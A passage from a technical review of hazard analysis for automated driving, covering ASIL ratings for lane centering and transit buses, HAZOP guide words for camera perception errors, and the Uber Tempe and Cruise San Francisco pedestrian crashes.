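The team derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional requirements from the FMEA and STPA results. The HAZOP contributed only indirectly, by helping the team identify the hazards whose ASILs the requirements inherit.

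The study excludes perception failures that occur without an electronic fault, such as a camera failing to detect lane markings in poor light, so its list of causes is of limited use for a learned lane detector. The severity and controllability ratings are still useful, because a car that leaves its lane puts people in the same danger whether the cause is a broken wire or a misread marking.

### One failure in different situations

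The team built its list of situations by combining four speed ranges, six types of road, the presence or absence of pedestrians, and whether the driver was performing a manoeuvre such as a lane change. This gives 96 combinations. Some make no sense, such as driving at over 130 km/h on a local street, and the team kept 48.

In one example, a car's system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided main road, where a barrier or strip of land separates the two directions of traffic. The driver is watching and is not manoeuvring. The car would probably hit a rigid object beside the road, and such a crash can be fatal, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than 10 per cent of their operating time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4. An attentive driver can simply steer, so the controllability is C1. The event is ASIL B under the sum rule.

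Each row below changes one thing about this event. All the ratings are from Becker and colleagues.

| Change | S | E | C | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | ASIL B |
| The driver is not watching | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| The car is travelling below 40 km/h | 1 | 4 | 1 | QM |
| The road is undivided | 3 | 3 | 1 | ASIL A |
| The car is travelling above 130 km/h | 3 | 3 | 1 | ASIL A |
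| The driver is carrying out a manoeuvre | 3 | 2 | 0 | QM |
| The system steers too much instead of too little | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |

The driver's attention makes the largest difference, moving the event's rating from B to D. Changing lanes has the opposite effect because the driver is already steering.

A situation with a worse possible crash can get a lower class if it is rarer, which explains the rows for the undivided road and the higher speed. On an undivided road, the car may hit oncoming traffic head-on, yet the class falls from B to A. Severity is already at the top of its scale, so a worse crash cannot raise it, while the lower exposure still reduces the sum. The presence of pedestrians can also lower the class. At 40 to 100 km/h on an undivided main road, the event is ASIL B without pedestrians and QM with them, because the team considered pedestrians on such roads rare.

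The team chose C3 for excessive steering, even with a driver who is watching, because it assumed no limit on how hard the system can turn the wheel. Some designs cap the torque at a level that a driver can override, but the team left such safeguards out of the hazard analysis and considered them only when it wrote the requirements. This is sensible, because a cap protects the driver only if it works. A carmaker that relies on one has to develop it to the level of the hazard it prevents.

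The list of situations omits road curvature, although Becker and colleagues write that how fast the car leaves its lane depends heavily on road geometry. As a rough calculation, suppose a car at 110 km/h has 90 centimetres to spare on each side. If its steering stops responding on a straight road while the car points half a degree off course, it crosses the line after about 3.4 seconds. In a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that continues straight crosses it after about one second. C1 is plausible for the straight road but hard to defend for the bend. If the team had added such bends and rated them E3 and C3, the event would have been ASIL C.

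### When the driver stops watching

The industry divides driving automation into levels. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives under some conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver under the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

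Becker and colleagues divided Level 2 into two cases because of reports that drivers misuse such systems. The design ensures that the driver stays engaged in the first case but not in the second, where the driver may be looking elsewhere when something fails. The table gives the worst rating for each hazard.

| Hazard | Level 1, and Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and Levels 3 to 5 |
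|---|---|---|
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of the system | B | D |
| Improper handover | B | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Interference with other systems | B | D |

The team considered how long distracted drivers take to respond. In one study it cites, drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration warned them that they were leaving the lane. Other studies suggest that drivers need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and over 300 metres in 10 seconds. Even 0.7 seconds is most of the one second available in the bend.

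The manufacturer of a Level 2 car can therefore justify ASIL B for four of the five hazards only if the car reliably keeps the driver engaged. Some cars check for hands on the steering wheel, and others may use a camera that faces the driver. If a neural network interprets the camera's images, the C1 rating depends on how often the network misclassifies a distracted driver as attentive. The HAZOP includes a malfunction of this sort, in which the monitor always reports the same state of attention.

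The driver's role also affects the design. If the driver is engaged, the system may be able to switch off and hand over immediately after a fault. If nobody is ready to take over, it may have to keep steering. For example, it can compare the commands from three controllers and exclude the controller whose command differs from the other two.

Becker and colleagues consider redundancy with identical components generally suitable at every level. At Levels 4 and 5, they call for detailed analysis before a developer relies on different components, such as cameras combined with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Preferring identical components makes sense for electronic faults, which are unlikely to affect three controllers at once. The preference is doubtful for learned components, because copies of one network share its errors and a vote among them would confirm those errors.

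### The same functions in a bus

Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, applied HAZOP and STPA to nine groups of driver assistance systems in a 40-foot city bus, including lane centering, emergency braking and a system that steers the bus up to the kerb. They also interviewed manufacturers, suppliers and transit agencies. In the HAZOP, they examined 55 functions and found 235 malfunctions. Across the whole study, they identified 18 hazards. The Federal Transit Administration, which sponsored the study, reports 21 safety goals in a summary with the same title.

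Two of the hazards apply to buses but not cars. The bus may move while a passenger door is open, or it may stop too far from the kerb for passengers, especially those with limited mobility, to get on and off safely. Either vehicle can roll over, but a bus is more likely to because of its dimensions.

Most ASILs for buses were about the same as for cars, but the steering hazards were rated ASIL C for buses and B for cars. The B matches the 2018 car ratings for too little steering and for unexpected loss of the system with an engaged driver, but not the rating for too much steering, which was already D.

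Cars and buses can get similar ASILs from different ratings. Becker and colleagues typically gave buses higher severity and exposure ratings where pedestrians and cyclists were involved, since buses spend much of their time among them. The bus driver's training then improved the controllability rating. If 90 to 99 per cent of trained bus drivers might be able to avert an event that fewer than 90 per cent of ordinary drivers could, the rating changes from C3 to C2. Suppose an event is S2, E3 and C3 for a car, and S3, E3 and C2 for a bus. Both add up to 8 and get ASIL B. If the bus then loses its driver, C2 becomes C3 and the event becomes ASIL C. The study notes that at Levels 4 and 5, driver training may no longer offset the higher severity and exposure ratings.

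Bus passengers also affect the ratings. Many stand or walk about, and those who sit rarely wear seat belts, so hard braking that would only startle people in a car can throw them to the floor. According to the transit agencies, drivers check the interior mirror and brake more gently when people are standing. An automatic system that brakes hard and long enough to endanger passengers may need sensors to detect when people are standing so that it can also brake more gently.

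False alarms are a greater problem in a bus than in a car. A bus takes longer to stop, so its detector has to recognise obstacles earlier, which tends to produce more false alarms. If the bus brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, standing passengers may fall. Developers may also need to retrain a car's detector before using it in a bus, because the cameras are in different positions.

The study could not resolve how to rate exposure for buses on fixed routes. Driving over a railway crossing might deserve a low exposure rating for vehicles in general, but a bus whose route includes a crossing may drive over it dozens of times a day. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in ISO 26262 on whether to use the general rating or one specific to the route. Interviewees gave similar examples, including a tourist district where cyclists often ride the wrong way down a one-way street. Drivers who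 know the route expect these cyclists, but a detector trained on typical city traffic may have had few examples of them in its training data, even though the bus would meet them often.

### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated vehicles. In the car study, Becker and colleagues rated every event C3 for Levels 4 and 5. Some of these vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals, and no regulation requires a backup system to take over if lane centering fails. Using C3 throughout is cautious, but controllability then no longer helps distinguish one event from another.

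The standard also counts what people outside the vehicle can do. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) analyses a vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. People outside matter most for this vehicle, since nobody is on board or supervising it.

If such a vehicle drifts into the nearest traffic lane, only the drivers coming up behind can prevent a crash. At 130 km/h they cover 36 metres every second. On a clear day with an empty lane beside them, many could brake or swerve in time, but in heavy traffic or spray far fewer could. If the vehicle instead fails to stop behind the road crew, the workers may have their backs to it and may not hear it over their machines, so a team would have little reason to choose a rating better than C3. Even when nobody is driving, the rating therefore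 still depends on the situation, but the team has to judge the reactions of people who have no training for the event and do not know that the vehicle is about to fail.

A slow vehicle on a hard shoulder can usually respond to a fault by stopping where it is, but a driverless car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new hazard.

### Dividing situations too finely

The exposure rating depends on how finely a team divides driving into situations. ISO 26262 suggests E4 for situations that take up more than 10 per cent of operating time, E3 for 1 to 10 per cent and E2 for less than 1 per cent. Suppose cars spend 20 per cent of their time at high speed on divided roads, and a failure there is rated S3 and C3. Treated as one situation, this is E4, so the failure is ASIL D. If the team separates day from night, dry roads from wet and light traffic from heavy, it gets eight situations.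 If these are equally common, each takes up 2.5 per cent of the time and is rated E3, which gives ASIL C. Dividing each into four by road curvature gives 32 situations of about 0.6 per cent each, which are E2 and ASIL B. The hazard takes the highest ASIL of any of its situations, but all 32 are now B, so the team has lowered the requirement by two levels without changing the car.

ISO 26262 tells teams to make sure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not lower the ASIL inappropriately. It does not specify how much detail is too much, so a reviewer has to judge. A practical check is to merge all situations that have the same severity and controllability, add up their shares of driving time and rate the total. In the example, this restores the 20 per cent and the ASIL D.

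Learned components make the problem harder. Engineers need to divide driving conditions finely to find those in which a detector fails, but the same divisions lower the exposure ratings. A team can avoid this by keeping two lists of conditions, a detailed one for finding and testing the detector's failures and a coarser one for choosing the ASIL.

### When raters disagree

Another objection is that different teams would give different ratings. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the malfunctions a HAZOP identifies depend on how the team defines the system and interprets the guide words, and on the analyst's judgment.

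Their tables also contain inconsistencies. Exposure depends only on the situation, so each situation should have the same exposure rating for every hazard. Yet driving below 40 km/h on an interstate is rated E4 in the table for too little steering and E2 in the table for too much. A comparison with the table for improper handover suggests a clerical error that shifted the ratings for eight consecutive situations up one row. The error changes the class of four events and appears in the tables for both Level 1 and Level 2 with an engaged driver. Anyone who uses a published worksheet to check other ratings, including those from language models, should expect the worksheet to contain some errors.

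The error does not affect the final result, because a hazard takes the worst rating among its situations and ten other situations are rated ASIL D. This answers some of the worry about disagreement, since a dispute over one row usually does not change the hazard's rating. Outsiders can also find mistakes because Volpe published the worksheet and not only the final ASILs.

The reply is weaker when a disagreement affects many rows at once. All ten ASIL D ratings depend on the assumption that an attentive driver cannot reliably correct a car that steers too much. A team that believed most drivers could would choose C2, and all ten ratings would become ASIL C. Tests with drivers could help settle that question, but adding more situations to the list would not.

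## A HAZOP of camera-based lane keeping

The Volpe analysis excluded cases where a working camera system misreads the road. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP to cover such cases and tries the method on several driving functions, including lane centering. The method starts after a team has identified the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane, and is used to find perception errors that could cause them.

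### When the car's model of the road is wrong

An automated car senses its surroundings, interprets the data, decides what to do and acts. The first two steps produce a model of the world that includes where the lane runs, which surfaces the car can drive on and what else is on the road. The decision software uses this model to plan a path and has no other source to check it against. If the model shows road where there is a ditch, even bug-free decision software will steer the car into the ditch.

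Molloy and McDermid call this a hazardous internal system state. It arises when the system's model of its environment or of itself differs significantly from reality. For example, a car's model of itself is wrong if the car plans its stopping distance as if its brakes worked when they have failed. The word "significantly" is necessary because every model is a little wrong, partly because images take time to process and have limited resolution. The paper gives no threshold, and a single one would not work because an error that is harmless on a straight road can put a car into oncoming traffic on a bend.

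A wrong model does not always lead to harm. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibilities for a robot that may have an object in its path, combining what is really there with what the model contains and each action the robot could take. If the object is there but missing from the model, and the robot keeps going, it hits the object. It also hits the object if the model is right and the robot keeps going anyway, but then the fault lies in the decision. An object that exists only in the model can also lead to harm, for example if a car stops at a roundabout for a non-existent cyclist and is hit from behind.

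### Choosing the guide words

SHARD, a simplified HAZOP for computer systems, dates from the 1990s. Molloy and McDermid decided against it because it assumes simple signals, such as a single number, and a camera image contains far more information. They instead took the eleven guide words of the classical HAZOP and asked what each could mean for perception.

| Guide word | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
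| No or not | Kept: a relevant object is missing from the model | A pedestrian half hidden behind another |
| More | Kept: several objects too many | Joints in a concrete taxiway reported as painted lines |
| Less | Kept: several objects too few | Two lane lines reported where there are four |
| As well as | Reinterpreted: an object that is not there | A cloud reported as a crossing lorry |
| Part of | Reinterpreted: an element of the scene is missing | Half the carriageway reported as drivable |
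| Other than | Reinterpreted: the wrong class | The moon reported as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Reinterpreted: the wrong sign | A left-hand bend reported as a right-hand one |
| Early, late | Kept: too early or too late for safe behaviour | A pedestrian detected a second before impact |
| Before, after | Dropped | – |
| Intermittent | Added | A cyclist who is in one image and missing from the next |

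They dropped "before" and "after" because what the model contains matters more than the order in which objects entered it. "Reverse" originally meant that a flow ran backwards, which makes no sense for a camera, so they gave it a new use.

The new meanings suit objects better than quantities. "More" now means several false objects, but a road has only one curvature at any point. In the lane centering tables, Molloy and McDermid therefore return to the classical meaning, a value that is too high. The new definition of "part of" is almost the same as that of "no", but the tables use it when the system recognises only some of the road, which is a different error and deserves its own row.

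The prompt "intermittent" came from experience with real malfunctions. It covers an object that the system repeatedly detects and loses, and one whose class keeps changing. A team could treat this as a special case of "no", but a separate prompt leads the team to consider what changes from one image to the next. Software needs several successive images to work out where a cyclist is heading. If it discards the object's history at every change of class, as Uber's did before the fatal Tempe crash in 2018, it may have no useful prediction even though it detects something in every image.

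Measurements on real cars also need this distinction. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, studied the dashboard display that tells drivers whether lane keeping has found the lane. They separate the rate at which the display switches to "not detected" from the rate at which it recovers:

Share of time not detected = loss rate ÷ (loss rate + recovery rate)

A system that loses the lane for one second in every ten and one that loses it for a minute in every ten minutes both lose it 10 per cent of the time. At 110 km/h, the first car travels about 31 metres during each loss and the second about 1.8 kilometres. The guide word "intermittent" fits the first failure and "no" fits the second, and they need different remedies.

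Hawkins and colleagues keep "intermittent" and suggest another addition, "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but believable. This is useful for learned components, because a simple range check catches a reported bend radius of two metres but not one of 250 metres when the true radius is 150.

### Drivable area on three kinds of road

Molloy and McDermid first describe a scenario for lane centering, in which a car must stay in the middle of its lane on a road with recognised markings. They then take six pieces of information that the function needs, including the drivable area, the lane markings and the curvature, and apply the guide words that fit. This gives 26 deviations. They follow each one on a motorway, on an A road (a British main road, often with oncoming traffic and no central barrier) and on an urban street.

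These are their results for the drivable area:

| Guide word | Motorway | A road | Urban street |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as | The car may drive on the hard shoulder or verge | On the verge, or in a bus or cycle lane | In a bus or cycle lane, or on the pavement |
| Part of | The car may use the wrong lane or stop suddenly | Same | Same |
| Not | The car may drive across traffic lanes | Same | Same |
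| Intermittent | The car drives erratically | Same | Same |
| Other than | As for "as well as" | As for "as well as" | As for "as well as" |

Every cell lists a possible collision, injury or death, so the consequences alone do not show which deviation to tackle first. The roads differ mainly in who might be hit, such as someone beside a broken-down car on the motorway or people on the pavement in town.

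The causes listed for "as well as" are incorrect interpretation of the camera data, a value out of range, and a conflict with stored data such as a map. The list omits environmental factors, which appear under "other than", although low sun on a wet verge could plausibly cause either error. "Incorrect interpretation" also has to cover everything that can go wrong in a neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, Molloy and McDermid distinguish an object the network never detects from one it detects but cannot classify and so discards. An engineer might address the first by adding training images and the second by changing the rule for discarding objects, so a more detailed list of causes would have made the tables more useful.

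The method's last column is for derived safety requirements, which reduce the chance of a cause or limit its consequences. The published tables omit this column, but the text gives examples from other functions, including cross-checks between sensors, sensors that diagnose their own failures, and a switch to a slower mode in bad weather. A cross-check for the guide word "as well as" would have to differ from road to road. A lidar can measure the height of a kerb, so in town a team could require the lidar to confirm the edge of the road. A motorway's hard shoulder is level with the lane beside it, so the check there would have to use a map or a second reading of the markings. Neither check shows whether a bus lane is open to cars at a given time.

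Under "Not", the system finds no lane. The scenario specifies that it should then warn the driver, but in one study production cars often failed to do so. Yang and colleagues compared the dashboard display with an independent camera system and with the driver's steering over 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production models, and estimated statistically when the markings were hard to perceive. The display reported "not detected" in only 47 per cent of the seconds when they were. In half the episodes in which the independent system had low confidence, the display never reported a loss. When the display did not report a loss and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60 per cent more over the next three seconds than when the display and the independent system agreed.

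The 47 per cent figure depends on the three signals making errors independently. Two cameras facing the same low sun may well fail together, and the statistical model would then count their shared mistake as agreement, making both seem more reliable than they are. The display may also differ from the software's internal state. Even so, a team should measure how often a driver warning appears before relying on it as a safeguard.

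### When a curvature error matters

A car going round a bend accelerates sideways at

a = v² / r

where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. Molloy and McDermid take a limit of 3 m/s² for normal driving from UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. (They also quote 4 and 5 m/s² for other conditions, not altogether consistently.) The lane centering tables deal with curvature twice, because the car uses the curvature ahead to choose its speed and the curvature where it is now to choose its steering angle.

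Suppose a car on an A road approaches a bend with a radius of 150 metres at 90 km/h (25 m/s), and its steering is limited to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². Taking the bend at that speed would require 25² / 150, or about 4.2 m/s², so the car should slow to about 76 km/h. If the camera system reports a radius of 250 metres, the bend appears to require only 2.5 m/s² and the car does not slow down. It drifts outwards in the bend and, if it starts 90 centimetres from the line, crosses it after about 1.2 seconds. By then a correct measurement of its position in the lane doesn't help, because the steering is already at its limit. In Britain, the car ends up in oncoming traffic on a left-hand bend and on the verge on a right-hand one.

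The opposite error is mostly a nuisance. If the real radius is 250 metres and the system reports 150, the car slows unnecessarily. According to the tables, a queue will then form on the A road and someone will overtake in frustration, while on a motorway another vehicle will cut into the gap. On a motorway at 110 km/h, neither error affects the speed if the real and reported radii both exceed about 310 metres, because the car can take any such bend at that speed within the limit.

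Errors in the current curvature matter at lower sideways accelerations too. The next table assumes that the system reports the road as 20 per cent less curved than it is, so the car steers 20 per cent too little. The last column gives the time the car takes to drift 90 centimetres.

| Road | Speed | Radius | Acceleration needed | Time to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 110 km/h | 1,000 m | 0.9 m/s² | 3.1 s |
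| A road | 90 km/h | 250 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1.9 s |
| Urban street | 50 km/h | 100 m | 1.9 m/s² | 2.2 s |

The street leaves about as little time as the A road, because its tighter bend offsets the lower speed.

A calculation like this can supply the missing threshold for "significantly". If the team wants at least three seconds before the car crosses the line, the error in sideways acceleration must stay below 0.2 m/s². That allows a curvature error of about 21 per cent on the motorway bend, 10 per cent on the street and 8 per cent on the A road. Three seconds is enough for an attentive driver. If a distracted driver needs ten seconds, the permitted error on the A road falls below 1 per cent, which a camera probably can't achieve, so the team would need another safeguard.

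A "reverse" error leaves the driver the least time to react. If the system reports the A road's left-hand bend as an equally sharp right-hand one and the car steers accordingly, it crosses the line after about 0.6 seconds, before most drivers would react. Molloy and McDermid recommend that software reject impossible values, such as a negative distance to the car in front, and mention a medical device involved in two deaths partly because it didn't do this. But a right-hand bend is a possible value, so the software would have to compare it with earlier images or a map to detect the error.

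A lane centering system also measures the car's position in the lane and steers back when it drifts, so a curvature error alone will often do less harm than these times suggest. However, the position and curvature measurements may come from the same camera, and worn markings can spoil both at once. The tables list them in separate rows. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that perception systems are prone to failures with a common cause and leave these failures for later work.

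### Guide words for a roadworks vehicle

Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) devised their own guide words for the driverless roadworks vehicle in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, with separate sets for perception, planning and action. Their words for perception are "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small", which mean much the same as "no", "as well as", "other than", "more" and "less". They have no word for timing or for detections that come and go.

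Analysts can use the planning words to find errors that a HAZOP of perception would miss, such as "relevant object not considered". The vehicle may have correctly detected a person on the hard shoulder but then dismissed them as irrelevant to its path. Its model of the world is right in this case, so there is no hazardous internal system state to find.

Bagschik and colleagues also used a database to pair 37 malfunctions with every scene in a simplified list, which gave 5,328 events for each of the vehicle's four operating modes. Automatic filters reduced these to between 344 and 377 per mode, and experts judged between 105 and 238 of those hazardous. One filter removed every event with more than one fault, following ISO 26262, and counted weather outside the vehicle's specified limits as a fault. It would therefore remove an event in which fog beyond those limits causes a learned detector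 to miss a person.

The vehicle's low speed makes many errors less serious. At 10 km/h, even a bend with a radius of 50 metres requires a lateral acceleration of only about 0.15 m/s². Stolte and colleagues, who rated the hazards of the same vehicle, reduced the risk further by capping its steering angle, so that it would enter the traffic lane more slowly and other drivers would have more time to react. The requirement to stay behind the hard shoulder markings then fell from ASIL D to ASIL B, but the cap itself had to meet ASIL D. The cap is a derived safety requirement that limits the harm from a perception error without improving perception.

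A steering cap that protects the car from a false curvature reading may also stop it from following a real bend at higher speeds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, describe a Hyundai Ioniq 5 that ran 1.2 metres wide on a sharp left-hand bend. They suspect the cause was a safety limit on steering torque or on how fast the steering angle can change.

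### Overlap, scale and missing rows

Molloy and McDermid admit that several of their guide words overlap, and suggest that with experience the list might be reduced to false positives and false negatives. The shorter list would save time, but it would no longer prompt a team to consider cases where the system recognises only half of the road.

The number of combinations is a larger problem. With 26 deviations and three types of road, lane centering needs 78 entries, and this covers only one camera-based function, without weather, traffic or operating modes. Using the 48 situations from the Volpe study instead would raise the total to 1,248. Molloy and McDermid suggest working at a fairly general level and skipping guide words that add nothing new. They also propose standard hazard lists that companies could share, as in civil aviation, where engineers extend a common list when a design is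 unusual. The list for the Airbus A380, which has landing gear wheels that steer, has to include landing with them at an angle. A shared list of lane keeping deviations seems feasible, but the causes would be harder to share because networks trained on different images fail in different places.

The published analysis is partial, and the part it covers has gaps. None of the 26 lane centering deviations uses the guide words "early" or "late", although the paper applies both to emergency braking. If the curvature value arrives half a second late at 90 km/h, the car travels straight on for 12.5 metres, which in a bend with a radius of 150 metres uses up about 52 of its 90 centimetres. The motorway entry for a missing value of the curvature ahead mentions death. The one for the current curvature mentions only confusion and frustration among other drivers, although a car that wanders across motorway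 lanes can kill people in that case too.

Starting from known weaknesses of neural networks instead of guide words would have turned up the late response. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses five such weaknesses. One is the networks' demand for computing power, which leads directly to a car that brakes or steers too late. But the paper assigns each weakness only one hazard and one set of ISO 26262 ratings, so it doesn't distinguish between a motorway and a street. A team could use the five weaknesses to identify causes and keep the guide words for the deviations.

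Molloy and McDermid say that cars already on the road have these problems, in reply to the possible objection that competent designers would catch anything so obvious. The more recent *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of lane keeping in production cars, supports this by documenting trouble with faint markings, merging lanes and sharp turns. In one case that Wang and colleagues took from it, a car on a pale road with white lines drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck passed on the left, and the driver took over.

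### What depends on the team

Guide words prompt questions, but analysts still have to think of the answers. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) attributes the success of a HAZOP largely to the analysts' ability and how they work together. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies SHARD to a robot that helps with breast screening, also stresses that analysts must think creatively. Stolte and colleagues report that the experts on the roadworks vehicle needed several rounds, even though their task was narrow and they had between one and more than ten years of experience. The experts added one safety goal about the brakes late, although it was closely related to an earlier one. Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can leave scenarios out.

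The guide word "intermittent" is useful, but a team that uses it can still easily miss hazards. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a depot where a central computer guides driverless delivery vans. It uses four guide words: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". "Intermittent" led the team to list an unreliable radio link separately from a dead one. For the depot's cameras and lidars, they listed complete loss of detection but not intermittent detection. All eight of their hazardous events are collisions with pedestrians, although the depot also has vehicles with people in them.

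Their ratings do vary with the situation. The requirement for the depot's sensors to detect obstacles is rated QM at low speed with pedestrians kept out, ASIL A at higher speed, and ASIL C if pedestrians can also walk about freely.

One of the requirements contains an arithmetic error. A van must stop if its radio link fails or lags for more than three seconds. This assumes that at 15 mph the van travels 10 metres in three seconds, which is the range of its own sensors. It would actually travel about 20 metres, so the limit should be closer to 1.5 seconds, before any allowance for braking. The guide word drew attention to the delay, but applying guide words does not check the arithmetic.

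Neither Pandey and colleagues nor Molloy and McDermid compared the hazards a team finds using the new guide words to those it finds without them. Bagschik and colleagues planned to check their computer-generated list of hazards against one drawn up by experts. That check would reveal hazards missing from one list, but not those missing from both.

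## Two robotaxi crashes in which no part failed

Crashes often reveal hazards that nobody had listed. In March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Investigators found no broken part in either car. ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise without a part failing.

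### Tempe, March 2018

Uber was testing a modified Volvo with one employee in it, an operator who sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at 72 km/h when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h and killed her.

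The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | – |
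| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

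The sensors detected her in good time, about 107 metres away. Two design choices made the software's predictions wrong. The software gave each class of object a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed. After each change it had only one position and no speed for the object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Once it had more positions, it used the assumed goal and predicted movement along the lane. A few positions from different moments would have shown her walking across the road.

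Uber's emergency rules used up the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited for one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert told her to. If the danger remained and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as they allowed. If the danger remained but such braking could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

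When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, it needed 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², or 21 metres at 0.92 g, the braking that police considered possible on that road. The limit on how fast braking could build up was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car had only 1.2 seconds left. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised this limit to 20 m/s³.

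The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

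An analyst would have needed to list at least two hazardous events. In the first, the car does not brake for a pedestrian who crosses between junctions. Uber's training staff used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, but the software's designers had made no provision for jaywalkers. In the second, the software holds back braking while the operator is not watching. Uber also knew that operators could be inattentive, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked the videos infrequently.

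The hazard's rating depends heavily on the operator. Suppose a team rates the missed pedestrian S3 and E3. In a test at the site, a police officer driving slowly could see a similar figure from 194 metres away, a distance that takes almost ten seconds to cover at 72 km/h. C1 is therefore reasonable for an attentive operator, which gives ASIL A. If the operator is watching television, the rating rises to C3, which gives ASIL C.

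The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the contributing factors, and found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated. The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and in late 2017 it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

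### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, commissioned two reports on its crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

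The Cruise car, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her towards the Cruise car.

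The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software could no longer track her reliably. She entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, and according to Exponent, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h.

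The car ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her for six metres at up to 12 km/h, until a slipping wheel caused the software to stop the car. The planned manoeuvre could have taken it up to 30 metres. Exponent found that the software had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software had recorded a side impact, although a camera on the left side showed her legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

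The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a car that cannot finish its trip. Cruise had a reason to automate this, since its stranded cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy criticism. The manoeuvre makes sense after a minor side impact.

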